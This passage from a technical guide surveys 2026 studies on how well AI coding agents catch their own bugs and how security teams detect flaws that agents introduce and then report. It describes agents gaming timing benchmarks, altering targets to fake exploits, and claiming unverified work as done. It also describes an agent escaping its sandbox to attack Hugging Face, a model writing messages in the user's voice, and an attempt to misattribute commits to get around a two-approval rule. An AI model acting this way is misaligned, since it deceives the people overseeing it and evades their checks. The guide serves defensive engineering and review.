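*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents avoid such bugs. Its benchmark, Foresight-SWE, contains 212 pairs of pull requests from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first pull request made its intended change but introduced a defect, and the second repaired it. The median gap was 88 days.

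One pair comes from Pytest, a testing tool for Python. A contributor changed how Pytest recognises virtual environments, the folders that hold a project's installed packages, so that it looked for Python's standard marker file. Environments created by the package manager conda lack this file, so Pytest started collecting test files from installed packages. The problem surfaced 23 days after the change.

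In the benchmark, an agent gets the original task with no hint of the defect. Patel and colleagues then run the tests from both pull requests on its code. The original tests show whether the agent completed the task, and the later tests show whether it avoided the defect. The *foresight resolve rate* is the share of tasks in which the code passes both sets.

Eleven models completed 60.7% of the tasks on average, but their average foresight resolve rate was only 14.8%, so about three quarters of the solutions that completed the task failed at least one test for the later defect. Claude Opus 5 had the highest foresight resolve rate, at 24.5%. Qwen3.8 Flash Next completed the most tasks (92.0%), but its foresight resolve rate was only 20.8%.

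An agent could fail here because it doesn't notice the problem or because it can't solve it. To find out which, Patel and colleagues gave five of the models the defective code and a description of the defect. The models repaired 91.2% of the defects on average, while their foresight resolve rate had been 19.9%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the foresight resolve rate also requires the agent to complete the original task. Even without that requirement, the five models had passed only 27.6% of the tests for the later defects on average. The main obstacle was therefore recognising the defects.

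One task that all eleven models failed involves a Python *generator*, which produces its values one at a time and can be read only once. A library built classes from a list of fields, and users could supply a function that changed the list first. The task was to run the user's function before the library checked the order of the fields. In simplified form, the result looks like this:

```python
fields = users_function(fields)   # may return a generator
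check_order(fields)               # reads all the values
build_class(fields)               # finds nothing left to read
```

The code works if the user's function returns a list, but if it returns a generator, the check uses up the values and the class gets no fields. The one-line fix, `fields = tuple(users_function(fields))`, stores the values so that the library can read them again. To notice the bug, the agent has to think about how other people use the function, which the task description doesn't mention.

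The benchmark contains only defects that human developers missed at first and found later. Agents probably avoid obvious bugs more often, so the 14.8% rate does not apply to bugs in general. The models did worse on defects that silently produce a wrong result (12.5%) than on those that raise an error (18.5%). The empty-password bug is silent because the login succeeds.

### Asking the agent to look for problems

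Patel and colleagues tried two ways to make agents notice more:

- *Proactive prompt:* an addition to the task tells the agent to look for cases that the description doesn't cover, for example by reading how other code calls the function it is changing. The agent should do this before starting, during the work and before submitting.
- *Self-review:* after the agent submits its code, the built-in review command of Claude Code or Codex asks it to inspect the result and repair any problems.

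| Model | Method | Completed the task | Also avoided the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Neither | 84.4% | 18.4% |
| | Proactive prompt | 82.6% | 31.6% |
| | Self-review | 69.8% | 24.1% |
| | Both | 70.3% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Neither | 77.8% | 24.5% |
| | Proactive prompt | 75.5% | 32.6% |
| | Self-review | 68.4% | 35.9% |
| | Both | 64.6% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Neither | 59.9% | 17.0% |
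| | Proactive prompt | 44.8% | 13.7% |
| | Self-review | 57.1% | 18.4% |
| | Both | 42.5% | 14.2% |

With self-review, Opus 5 produced 24 more solutions that passed both sets of tests, but completed 20 fewer of the original tasks. It also remained far below the 91.5% it reached when it was told what the defect was. The proactive prompt worked better for GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced 28 more solutions that passed both sets and completed only four fewer tasks. The same prompt made Sonnet 5 worse on both measures. A team should therefore test such a prompt on its own model and tasks before making it standard.

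A task from aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, shows how an agent can find the hidden problem and still fail the original task. The original pull request stopped cancelled requests from releasing a connection too early, but it blurred the difference between releasing a connection and closing it. Without extra instructions, Opus 5 made the same mistake as the human developer. With the proactive prompt, it avoided the mistake but made further clean-up changes that broke the original task's tests.

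### Reviewing code that is already correct

A reviewing agent may also change correct code. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, gave Claude Code 30 pull requests for ten open-source projects. Wynter had planted defects in 25 of them and left five correct. The agents had to review each pull request against the project's conventions and fix any problems. Each model did this five times per pull request.

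On the five correct pull requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 64% of runs, Claude Fable 5.1 in 80% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 100%. In its remaining runs, Fable deleted the new feature. When the agents worked from the findings of CodeAssure, a commercial code checker, they did not change the code in any of the 75 runs.

Five pull requests are a small sample, and the two groups had different instructions. The agents with the checker had to fix whatever it found, and it found nothing in these pull requests. The result is therefore better evidence about the instruction "review this and fix any problems" than about the checker. Wynter, who works for the company that makes CodeAssure, suggests that agents take this instruction as a sign that there are problems. The experiment didn't measure whether the needless edits broke anything.

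Deletion was common on the defective pull requests too. Working alone, Fable got rid of the defect in 100 of 125 runs, but in 44 of those it did so by removing the feature, usually by deleting a file the pull request had added. A reviewer who checks only that the problem is gone would count these removals as repairs.

### A fresh session with the same model

When a model reviews its work in the session where it wrote it, its earlier reasoning is still in the context and may make it more willing to approve the result. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared this with a review in a new session that contained only the finished work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and each piece then received five planted errors. The same model reviewed them:

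| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Same session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same session, second pass | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% |

On a score that combines both columns, a review in a fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a single review there. An earlier version of the paper also reported a clear advantage over the single review, but that result came from the first of three runs. It disappeared when Song averaged the runs, leaving out one with doubtful records.

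There appears to be no such comparison for coding sessions that have run for hours and gone through compaction. In those sessions, the agent may no longer have the reasons for its code in context, so using a fresh reviewer loses less information.

Models still favour their own code when they review it in a fresh session. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models review code that the same ten models had written for real Python projects. Each model judged 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones, without being told who had written them. The reviewers started in a clean environment and could write and run tests.

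The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but 37% to 52% of the wrong ones by other models. They also rejected their own correct code less often than other models'. They were more lenient towards their own work in general, which is different from judging it more accurately. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models'. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference.

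Cuadron and Gupta had removed identifying information from the Git history, so the models must have been reacting to the code itself. *Style, Not Self* (2026) attributes much of this kind of preference to visible style. Claude Haiku was shown pairs of solutions to short exercises in which only one solution had a documentation comment. It chose the solution with the comment 84% of the time when comparing its own code with another model's, and 76% of the time when neither solution was its own.

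Knowing that it wrote the code can further bias a model's review. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated their own patches for real repair tasks as more correct than identical patches attributed to other models. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found no such bias when models revised text. They rejected valid corrections to their own drafts about as often as models that had not written them.

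### A different model

Having a different model review the code doesn't make the review reliable either. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the reviewing models were right 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct implementations, and the other seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones.

An approval from such a reviewer is only weak evidence that a change is correct. Suppose 20 out of 100 changes contain a bug, and the reviewer rejects 25% of the faulty changes and accepts 90% of the correct ones, which is about as good as the best model in the experiment at telling them apart. It approves 15 faulty changes and 72 correct ones, so the share of faulty changes falls from 20% before review to 15/87, or about 17%, among the approved ones.

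*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) found that three Claude 5.5 models accepted fewer wrong patches for Django, a Python web framework, when they reviewed at high effort. Even at high effort, they wrongly accepted far more patches than they wrongly rejected, though unusually strict tests may explain part of this.

If the reviewer also rewrites the code, its strength as a programmer matters. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested this on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution, and a reviewer that couldn't run the code returned either the same program or a corrected one. These are the shares of problems solved:

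| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, it fixed 26 and broke 5. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13, in one case by replacing a working method with a new one that failed. Claude was the better programmer on these problems, so it may have succeeded as a reviewer because of its ability rather than because it was a different model. Xiang and colleagues suggest telling the reviewer to decide whether the code needs a change before writing one.

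Reviews by two different models can find more errors than two reviews by the same model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 150 planted errors and added reviewers from other companies. GPT-5.4 on its own did about as well as Opus 4.6 in a fresh session. One review by each model found 56.7% of the errors combined, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6. But the pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may again come from a stronger reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, did no better than Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work.

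Splitting the review among agents that each look for one type of problem costs more and may not help much. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) found no advantage over a single agent, but the study used GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, and rated the review comments rather than counting bugs.

### Compilers, checkers and tests

Compilers, tests and *static analysis tools*, which examine code without running it, don't depend on a model's judgement, but they find only the kinds of problem that somebody has set them up to check for. Wynter ran nine free tools with standard settings on the pull requests, and together they found 8 of the 31 planted defects. Most of the other 23 broke project-specific rules that the tools had no checks for, such as which part of a program may use which other part. CodeAssure detected all 31, but it had been configured with each project's rules,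 including the types of rule that Wynter broke to plant the defects.

Agents repair problems much more often when a report gives the location. A repair counted as a success only if the code compiled and kept the feature. By that measure, Haiku succeeded in 26% of runs alone and in 69% with CodeAssure's findings. Sonnet improved from 46% to 90%, and Fable from 45% to 93%. CodeAssure also reported when an agent had deleted a new file. Sonnet removed the feature in 29 of 125 runs without that warning and in 2 runs with it.

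GitHub's Copilot code review, which uses a model and had no special instructions for these projects, did not significantly change how many defects Haiku and Sonnet repaired. Each agent also edited correct code after 12 of 15 Copilot reviews.

An incomplete report can make an agent stop too early. In one pull request, a changed function left four calls broken, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four out of five runs, Haiku then repaired only that call. Without the report, it fixed all four calls every time.

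For the invoice service, no general tool is likely to know that an empty password must fail. A test can check it directly:

```python
def test_empty_password_is_refused(test_user):
    assert not password_ok(test_user, "")
```

This test will catch the bug every time it runs, but somebody has to think of empty passwords to write it. If the agent overlooked that case in its code, it may also overlook it in its tests. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of submitting wrong work.

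### Human reviewers

Many agent-written changes get no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular open-source projects. Agents alone reviewed 7,625, humans alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034. Most of the rest had no recorded review, although a maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment.

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026), projects adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6% of those from agents. Adoption is an imperfect measure of quality, because a project can ignore a good suggestion or accept a bad one. No 2026 study appears to have measured how many bugs human reviewers catch in agents' code, so they can't be compared directly with the model reviewers. Humans do miss some bugs, since every defect in Foresight-SWE reached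 a released or shared version of a project.

A person can help an agent fix a bug without finding its cause. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents series of 20 requests on the same project, each building on the code from the previous ones. The agents finished 51% of these series on average with all the hidden tests passing. In another experiment, the agents received the message "verification failed" after each wrong result and had one chance to repair it, which raised the average to 59%. However, with these repair attempts, the agents more often broke something that had worked before.

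Details make the message more useful. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of saying only that something was wrong. So "I could log in with an empty password" would probably help the invoice agent more than "the login is broken". Occasional false alarms did little harm. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected one correct result in ten, the share of finished projects fell by at most two percentage points.

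Checking early also helps, because requests that built on an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as those that built on sound code. Code with a repaired mistake was as good to build on as code that had never had one.

### A review plan for the invoice service

No study has compared all these reviewers on the same bugs, so any combination rests partly on judgement. A reasonable plan for the invoice service is:

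1. **Run the fixed tools.** The agent runs the compiler or type checker, the static analysis tools and all the tests, and repairs what they report. The reviewer checks that it hasn't deleted a feature to clear a warning.
2. **Start a fresh review.** A strong model, preferably not the one that wrote the code, receives the task and the diff. It can run the code but not edit it, which prevents needless changes. For each problem it reports, it must supply an input that shows the problem.
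3. **Have a person try the risky parts.** For the login, this means trying an empty password, a wrong one and another user's password. The person should also read the changed lines, even if the model has approved them.
4. **Turn each confirmed bug into a test.** The test should fail before the repair and pass afterwards. The agent then runs the other tests again, because the repair may have broken something else.

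## When an agent creates the flaw it reports

In a security audit, an agent mainly produces a list of findings about other people's code. Some may describe a *self-made flaw*, a defect the agent introduced with its own edits. The hypothetical invoice agent reports one by accident because it has lost the record of opening the login. Security teams have seen real agents report self-made flaws, but their accounts suggest that those agents were trying to make an exploit work and hadn't forgotten their edits.

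### What security teams have seen

Cloudflare's engineers treat editing the source to make an exploit work as a habit that a harness has to counter, but they don't say how often it happens, show a transcript or explain the cause. They also describe two other kinds of worthless report. An agent may write a test that proves only a truism, such as that `exec()`, a command for running code, runs code. Or it may build a working exploit that proves nothing because its assumptions about the attacker make no sense.

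An agent can also create a flaw by changing the system around the code. PentesterLab's *Reward hacking, shrinking harnesses, LLM-first SAST and agents that cheat* (2026) summarises the security company Securifera's account of working with agents that carry out attacks. According to that account, an agent asked to prove that a flaw is exploitable may quietly change the target's configuration, use information an attacker wouldn't have, or alter the original assumptions. On the invoice service, for example, an agent might switch on a developer mode that skips the login. The source code diff would be empty, even though the agent had created the flaw.

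Both accounts come from people who run these agents and have had to defend against this behaviour, so they are good evidence that it happens, but they don't show how often.

### No complete case so far

The login example involves a bypass, a lost record and a false report. The behaviour at Cloudflare involves only the bypass and the false report. The engineers also saw agents forget earlier findings when the context window filled up, but they describe that as a separate problem.

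*System cards*, the documents AI companies publish about the testing of a new model, contain further examples. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a three-day session in which the agent lost track of a goal. The user had asked it to run a scan and then check that the resulting billing figures were correct. The agent mentioned the billing check several times, most recently at turn 958. At turn 1,082, it still hadn't looked at the billing figures, but it announced that the scan was complete and asked whether the user needed anything else. Anthropic doesn't say whether compaction played a part.

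Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses by its own staff of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model. In 41 of them, Claude stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one case, it concluded that it had found a security issue from a test it hadn't run. Anthropic names the missing test as the cause of this unfounded finding. Claude sorted the cases itself, so the counts include only problems it recognised.

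Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports fewer reckless actions. In the largest group of those that remained, Claude destroyed its own work. Anthropic quotes no examples, so it is unclear whether Claude failed to recognise the work as its own.

None of these accounts describes a single agent that created a bypass, lost the record of it, and then made a false report. They document these steps separately, and it is an inference that the steps also occur together.

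### Explanation 1: the agent lost the record

This happens in the login example. The transcript should first show the agent making an edit for a different purpose, such as reaching the pages behind the login. It should then show the context being compacted or cleared, and later the agent coming across the edit's effect. The agent doesn't mention the edit in its reasoning before the report.

The Claude Code bug that Anthropic fixed in April 2026 caused only a partial loss of this kind, because the edits remained visible to the agent.

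### Explanation 2: the agent changed the conditions

An agent may also alter the target because the job requires a working exploit and it has failed to exploit the original. The transcript should then show a failed exploit, an edit, a successful exploit and a report, probably within a few steps. The edit is still in the agent's context when it writes the report, but the agent doesn't mention it.

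The behaviour Cloudflare describes fits this explanation best, because the agents edit the code to make their exploits work. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a post about tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes the loop in which this could happen. The model writes code to trigger a suspected bug, compiles it and runs it. If nothing happens, the model examines the failure, adjusts its hypothesis and tries again. It could end the loop with a success by changing the code it is testing. The engineers also found that models asked for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any.

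A harness can add to the pressure. Cloudflare's harness marks any hunt without findings as "shallow" and runs it again, because a suspiciously fast, empty hunt often means something crashed. This is a sensible way to catch crashes, but it also gives the agents another chance to report a false finding in sound code.

Models take similar shortcuts outside security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a test in which the model had to make a training program faster, as measured by the time one function call took. The model moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed call, which then only looked up the result. In a forecasting test, it found the data the grader would use and trained on them. Anthropic excluded the affected runs from the scores.

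In a third case, the model had been optimising a program and then ran about 160 further experiments, mostly with identical code, in search of a lucky measurement. The typical time was about 7.58 microseconds. It recorded 7.473 as a new best, although this was only about two standard deviations below the usual result. If the measurements vary randomly in the usual bell-shaped way, a single run is that fast about 2.3% of the time. The chance of at least one such result in 160 runs is

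1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.98.

An exploit that depends on timing can produce a misleading success in the same way, so a report should state how many attempts the agent made.

PentesterLab also describes a far more serious shortcut, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agent was looking for the answers to the benchmark it was supposed to solve. Hugging Face's timeline of the attack contains roughly 17,600 actions, so an agent can pursue a shortcut for a long time without losing track of its goal.

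### Explanation 3: the agent credited the edit to someone else

The agent may misread who made an edit even when the record of that edit is still in its context. It would see its own edit to `password_ok` in the transcript and still describe it as the developers' code or the user's choice.

The best evidence for such mix-ups involves messages that Claude wrote as if it were the user. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking Claude to preview an article and list its five worst typos. Claude listed them, then wrote in the user's voice, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the typos. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude insisted that he had written the message. In another session, Claude asked whether to continue a search for cheap flights, then answered its own question with a message thanking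 itself and saying that this was enough.

Dwyer's follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), adds two cases from other users. In one, Claude told itself to shut down a rented server and then attributed the instruction to the user. In the other, it asked whether to commit its work and took its own question as approval.

Dwyer suspected that the harness was labelling the model's reasoning as user messages. If so, this was a software bug, and the model was reading the labels correctly. After he published the article, people reported similar mix-ups in other products, including ChatGPT, so a bug specific to Claude Code is less likely to be the only cause. The mix-ups also seemed more common when a conversation had nearly filled the context window. These reports are anecdotes, and none involves an edit to code.

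An agent can also enter the wrong author in the commit history. In one of the 886 uses that Anthropic examined, Claude was helping to merge a pull request that needed two approvals because an agent had written the commits. Claude followed a note it had saved earlier and tried to recreate the commits under the user's name so that one approval would be enough, but a permission check blocked it. If this had succeeded, a later session could have read the history correctly and still concluded that the user had written the code.

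An agent's claim that it has checked where something came from is also weak evidence. In one case from the Opus 4.8 card, a researcher asked Claude which model had produced a set of conversations. A helper agent could not tell and guessed Opus 4.7, which Claude reported as a fact it said it had verified. A colleague of the researcher later confirmed that the model was Haiku 4.5, as was already recorded in the project's notes.

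### Telling the explanations apart

For the open login, the three explanations predict different transcripts:

| | Lost record | Changed conditions | Wrong author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the edit | To test other pages | To make the exploit work | Either |
| Model's input at the time of the report | No record of the edit | The edit and the failed attempts before it | The edit |
| Steps just before the report | The agent comes across the open login | Failed exploit, edit, successful exploit | The agent describes the line as someone else's |
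| Mention of the edit in the report | None | None, or a misleading one | The edit appears under the wrong name |

To use the table, an investigator needs the exact text that the harness sent to the model just before the report. The saved transcript may still contain the edit from step 40 even if the model's context no longer did. Someone who searches only the transcript could wrongly conclude that the agent ignored a record that was in its context.

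The model's written reasoning can help, but it may be incomplete. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Dwyer's typo case shows that asking the agent afterwards is no more reliable.

Repeated runs provide stronger evidence, as they do when an engineer tests whether compaction caused an error. The investigator changes one thing at a time and compares the number of false reports. For the second explanation, the restart has to come before the edit, because otherwise the agent has already altered the target. The explanations predict the following results, which nobody appears to have tested:

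| Change | Lost record | Changed conditions | Wrong author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the edit back into the context, without naming its author | Fewer false reports | Little change | Little change |
| Tell the agent that "not exploitable" is an acceptable result | Little change | Fewer false reports | Little change |
| Label every edit with its author | Fewer, if this restores the record | Little change | Fewer false reports |

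More than one explanation can apply to the same report. An agent might open the login to make an exploit work, lose its record of the edit through compaction, and later find the open login again. The safeguards below matter in such cases because most of them work regardless of why the agent made the edit.

### Safeguard 1: state the attack before filing

An agent at Cloudflare cannot file a finding until it has stated the *threat model*: who the attacker is, and which boundary the attack crosses or which assumption it breaks. The required output format puts these fields first. For the open login, the entry could look like this:

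```
attacker:         anyone on the internet who knows a user name
starts with:      no password, no access to the server or database
boundary crossed: from logged out to logged in as that user
allowed actions:  requests to the public website only
```

This rule removes reports such as "a user who can write to the database can write to the database", in which the attacker crosses no boundary. It wouldn't remove the report about the open login, because that attack is realistic and would be serious if the flaw existed in the original code.

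The last line helps against changed conditions, because an attacker limited to the public website can't switch on a developer mode. But the agent might still switch it on while preparing the test. PentesterLab therefore advises teams to enforce the attacker's position and starting conditions in the system as well as state them in the prompt. In practice, the account that runs the exploit should have no permission to change the target.

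The prompt is still worth improving. PentesterLab passes on advice from the security firm Trail of Bits to give Codex the threat model, let it write its own goal, and have it search that goal for shortcuts before it starts. The goal should also state which findings don't count. For the invoice service, it could rule out any that depend on a change to the code, settings or data.

### Safeguard 2: run the proof on untouched code

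Cloudflare requires every confirmed finding to have a proof-of-concept test that runs against the original code. The engineers treat a finding without a working proof as fake. Testing the original code is the most direct defence against a flaw the agent introduced, because that code doesn't contain the agent's edit.

For the invoice service, the test can send a wrong password to the login page, as an attacker would:

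```python
def test_wrong_password_is_refused(service):
    reply = requests.post(service + "/login",
                          data={"user": "anna", "password": "wrong"})
    assert reply.status_code == 401
```

The code 401 means that the service refused the login. If the flaw exists, the service lets the user in and the test fails. The harness, or a person, then carries out the check without the agent:

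1. Make a clean build as at handover, but from the baseline commit. Its packages must be separate, because a shared installation could load the agent's altered login code.
2. Add the test user to the new database and start the service.
3. Copy in only the test file, and run it against both the new copy and the agent's copy.

The two results together show where the flaw came from:

| Agent's copy | Untouched copy | Meaning |
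|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The flaw was there before the agent began |
| Fails | Passes | The agent's changes to the code, settings or data created the flaw |
| Passes | Fails | The flaw was there, and the agent has since repaired it |
| Passes | Passes | The test doesn't reproduce the flaw |

In the login example, the test fails on the agent's copy and passes on the untouched one. The team should reject the security report and remove the bypass before handover.

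A test can also fail for an unrelated reason. If the service in the new copy hasn't started, the request causes a connection error, and a harness that checks only whether the test failed could count this as proof of the flaw. The harness should check that the test failed because the service accepted the wrong password. A second test that logs in with the right password confirms that the service is running.

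The proposed patch provides another check. Cloudflare requires a patch with every confirmed finding, and its repair agent looks for a test that fails before the patch and passes afterwards. For the open login, the agent's patch would replace `return True` with the hash comparison. Git can't apply that patch to the baseline, because the function doesn't contain `return True` there. An error here strongly suggests that the agent wrote the patch for its own edit.

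Retesting a report on a clean copy of the source code can miss a flaw the agent created elsewhere. Suppose the agent gave an ordinary test user administrator rights in the database and then reported that ordinary users can open the administration pages. The report would seem correct on the clean copy if it used the same database. PentesterLab recommends reproducing every successful exploit from the expected starting position, which includes the attacker's knowledge and permissions and the state of the target.

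The test file can also change the program's behavior without editing any source file. For example, a Python test can replace, at runtime, the function that compares password hashes. The safest proof of a flaw therefore runs outside the program and communicates with it only over the network.

Some flaws are hard to test this way, especially memory errors deep inside a program. In one example from Cloudflare, an agent compiled a parsing loop of about thirty lines and ran it with memory protection switched on, which showed that the loop was reading from the wrong place in memory. Anyone can rerun such a fragment, but someone should also compare it with the original source, because the agent could have introduced the error while copying the loop.

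### Safeguard 3: check the citations mechanically

Cloudflare uses ordinary code, without a model, to check that the files and paths in a finding exist and that the patch and test are syntactically valid. This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, so it can run on every finding before a model examines it.

Checking that the files and names cited in a report exist catches invented evidence, such as a reference to `app/login.py` in a project that has no such file, but it doesn't show that the finding is true. The login report would pass because `app/auth.py` exists and contains `password_ok`. A stricter check could compare the lines quoted in the report with the baseline. The quoted `return True` would not match, and the harness could flag the report before anyone started a server.

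### Safeguard 4: give disproof to a separate agent

Cloudflare uses a separate agent to try to disprove each finding. Its engineers warn that an agent allowed to grade its own work will confirm everything it produces. The reviewing agent can't file findings, so it can't replace a rejected finding with one of its own.

*Project Glasswing* reports that a reviewer with a different prompt and a different model catches much of the noise that the first agent misses when it checks itself. The engineers found this far more effective than telling one agent to be careful. They also ask separately whether the code has a bug and whether an outside attacker can reach it, because models answer each question better on its own. The post gives no figures for either comparison.

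The reviewer needs the untouched code as well. If it reads the agent's copy, it will find a login function that accepts any password and correctly conclude that the login is open. Even a different model with no history of the job can therefore confirm a flaw that the agent introduced.

Cloudflare sends the findings that survive to a second system, which runs on a different model. An agent in that system checks whether the bug still exists in the latest official version of the code and whether an attacker could reach it in the running service. This gives the company another chance to reject a flaw that the reporting agent created, provided that agent's edit never entered the official version.

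Experiments by Cuadron and Gupta showed that model reviewers often make mistakes, so a reviewer's approval shouldn't outweigh a failed proof. A reviewer whose only job is to disprove reported bugs may also reject real ones. Cloudflare doesn't estimate how many bugs its system misses, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real codebase.

The safeguards catch different kinds of false report:

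| False report | Threat model | Proof on untouched code | Mechanical check | Separate reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opened the login in the source | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it, unless it compares lines with the baseline | Probably catches it if it reads the baseline |
| The agent changed a user's rights in the database | Probably misses it | Catches it if the database is new too | Misses it | May catch it |
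| "A database administrator can change the database" | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Probably catches it |
| The report cites a file that doesn't exist | Misses it | Probably catches it | Catches it | Probably catches it |

### Planted secret strings

XBOW, a company whose AI agents attack web applications to find security holes, uses planted secret strings as proof that an attack worked. The tester puts a random string where only a successful attack should reach, such as in another customer's invoice. If the agent returns the string, a program can compare it with the original, so no model has to judge whether the exploit is convincing. The agent can't realistically guess a random 128-bit string, which has 2¹²⁸ possible values.

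The method fails if the agent can alter the target. Once the invoice agent has made `password_ok` accept everything, it can log in as the other customer, open the invoice and return the correct string. The string proves that the agent reached the invoice, but not that the original service would have let it in. An agent with access to the database could read the string there without attacking the website.

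Hiding the string elsewhere on the same machine may not be enough. Anthropic reports that during external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but a string planted among those files would no longer have been useful as proof.

Planted strings become much more reliable if the tester repeats the attack on a target the agent has never controlled:

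1. The agent submits its attack as a script.
2. The tester starts a fresh copy of the service from the baseline on a separate machine.
3. The tester plants a new random string there.
4. The script runs from outside, with only the permissions that the threat model allows.
5. A program checks whether the script returns the new string.

A script that just prints the old string fails at step 5, and so does one that relies on the agent's bypass. The method works best for attacks that reveal data. An attack that crashes the service or deletes an invoice doesn't return a string, so it needs another kind of test.

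### How many findings survive

By June 2026, the discovery system at Cloudflare had produced 20,799 raw candidates. The engineers tune it to over-report, because several minor weaknesses can sometimes add up to a serious attack. They publish these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates | 20,799 |
| Survived validation | about 12,057 |
| In the shared system, including findings from another source | 13,841 |
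| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Set aside, for example as low-risk or in the wrong repository | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

About 58% of the candidates passed validation. Of the other 8,700 or so, some duplicated another finding, some needed a person to reproduce them, and some went to a different process. The validator rejected the rest after disproving the threat model, the exploit path, the affected code or the evidence.

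Cloudflare has no separate category for flaws that the agents introduced themselves. Those that the validator caught are presumably among the rejections, along with impossible attacks and invented evidence. Readers therefore can't tell from the totals how often agents create the bugs they report, or how many of these bugs pass validation unnoticed.

The share of candidates that the validator rejected fell from 40% to 11%, which Cloudflare attributes to giving the hunting agents better background information. The agents may also be creating fewer flaws, but the overall rejection rate doesn't measure that separately.

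A team could measure this by saving the results of every proof on both the agent's copy and the untouched copy, and recording findings that reproduce only on the agent's copy as a separate category. For older findings, the team could inspect a random sample of rejections. If it checked 300 and found no self-made flaws, it could be about 95% confident that such flaws accounted for less than 1% of all rejections, since (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

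## Tracing a flaw to the change that introduced it

A test on an untouched copy of the code shows whether a flaw was there before the agent began. If it wasn't, the team still needs to know which edit caused it and what the agent wanted that edit for. An investigator can find out in five steps:

1. Reproduce the flaw in the agent's current code.
2. Run the same test on the baseline.
3. If the flaw is absent there, search the agent's commits by halving.
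4. Read the diff of the commit that the search finds.
5. Find the edit in the transcript and read why the agent made it.

Testing comes before reading because any large diff contains suspicious lines, and most of them have nothing to do with the flaw.

### The open login, step by step

Suppose the invoice agent worked on a branch called `agent-work` and had made 16 commits by step 200, when it reported the open login. The investigator writes a script that tries a wrong password, and saves it outside the project so that switching to an older version doesn't remove it:

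```sh
#!/bin/sh
# ../run-notes/check-login.sh
../run-notes/start-clean.sh || exit 125   # build, new database, default settings
code=$(curl -s -o /dev/null -w '%{http_code}' \
       -d 'user=anna&password=wrong' http://localhost:8000/login)
../run-notes/stop.sh
case "$code" in
  401)     exit 0 ;;     # refused
  200|302) exit 1 ;;     # logged in
  *)       exit 125 ;;   # no clear answer
esac
```

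The exit codes follow the convention in Git's manual. A code of 0 means the version is good, and any code from 1 to 127 means it is bad, except 125, which makes Git skip the version. A service that fails to start therefore doesn't count as evidence either way.

The investigator then tests the current code and the baseline in a fresh copy:

```
git status --short                        # prints nothing
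git clone . ../invoices-trace
cd ../invoices-trace
../run-notes/check-login.sh; echo $?      # 1: logged in
git checkout agent-baseline
../run-notes/check-login.sh; echo $?      # 0: refused
```

The baseline rejects the wrong password, and a second login confirms that it accepts the right one, so one of the 16 commits made the login accept a wrong password.

The baseline also needs the package versions it had at the time. Over several years of a project's history, one set of installation commands may not work for every commit. Patel and colleagues had to work out separate commands for each commit they tested, partly because projects move their lists of test packages between files. For 16 commits from one day, the same commands usually work unless the agent changed the packages.

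Git can now run the search by itself:

```
git bisect start agent-work agent-baseline
git bisect run ../run-notes/check-login.sh
```

It tests a commit in the middle of the range and discards the half that can't contain the first bad commit:

| Test | Commit | Wrong password | Commits still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Accepted | 1 to 8 |
| 2 | 4 | Accepted | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | 2 | Refused | 3 and 4 |
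| 4 | 3 | Accepted | 3 |

Searching *n* commits this way takes about log₂ *n* tests, so 1,000 commits would need about ten.
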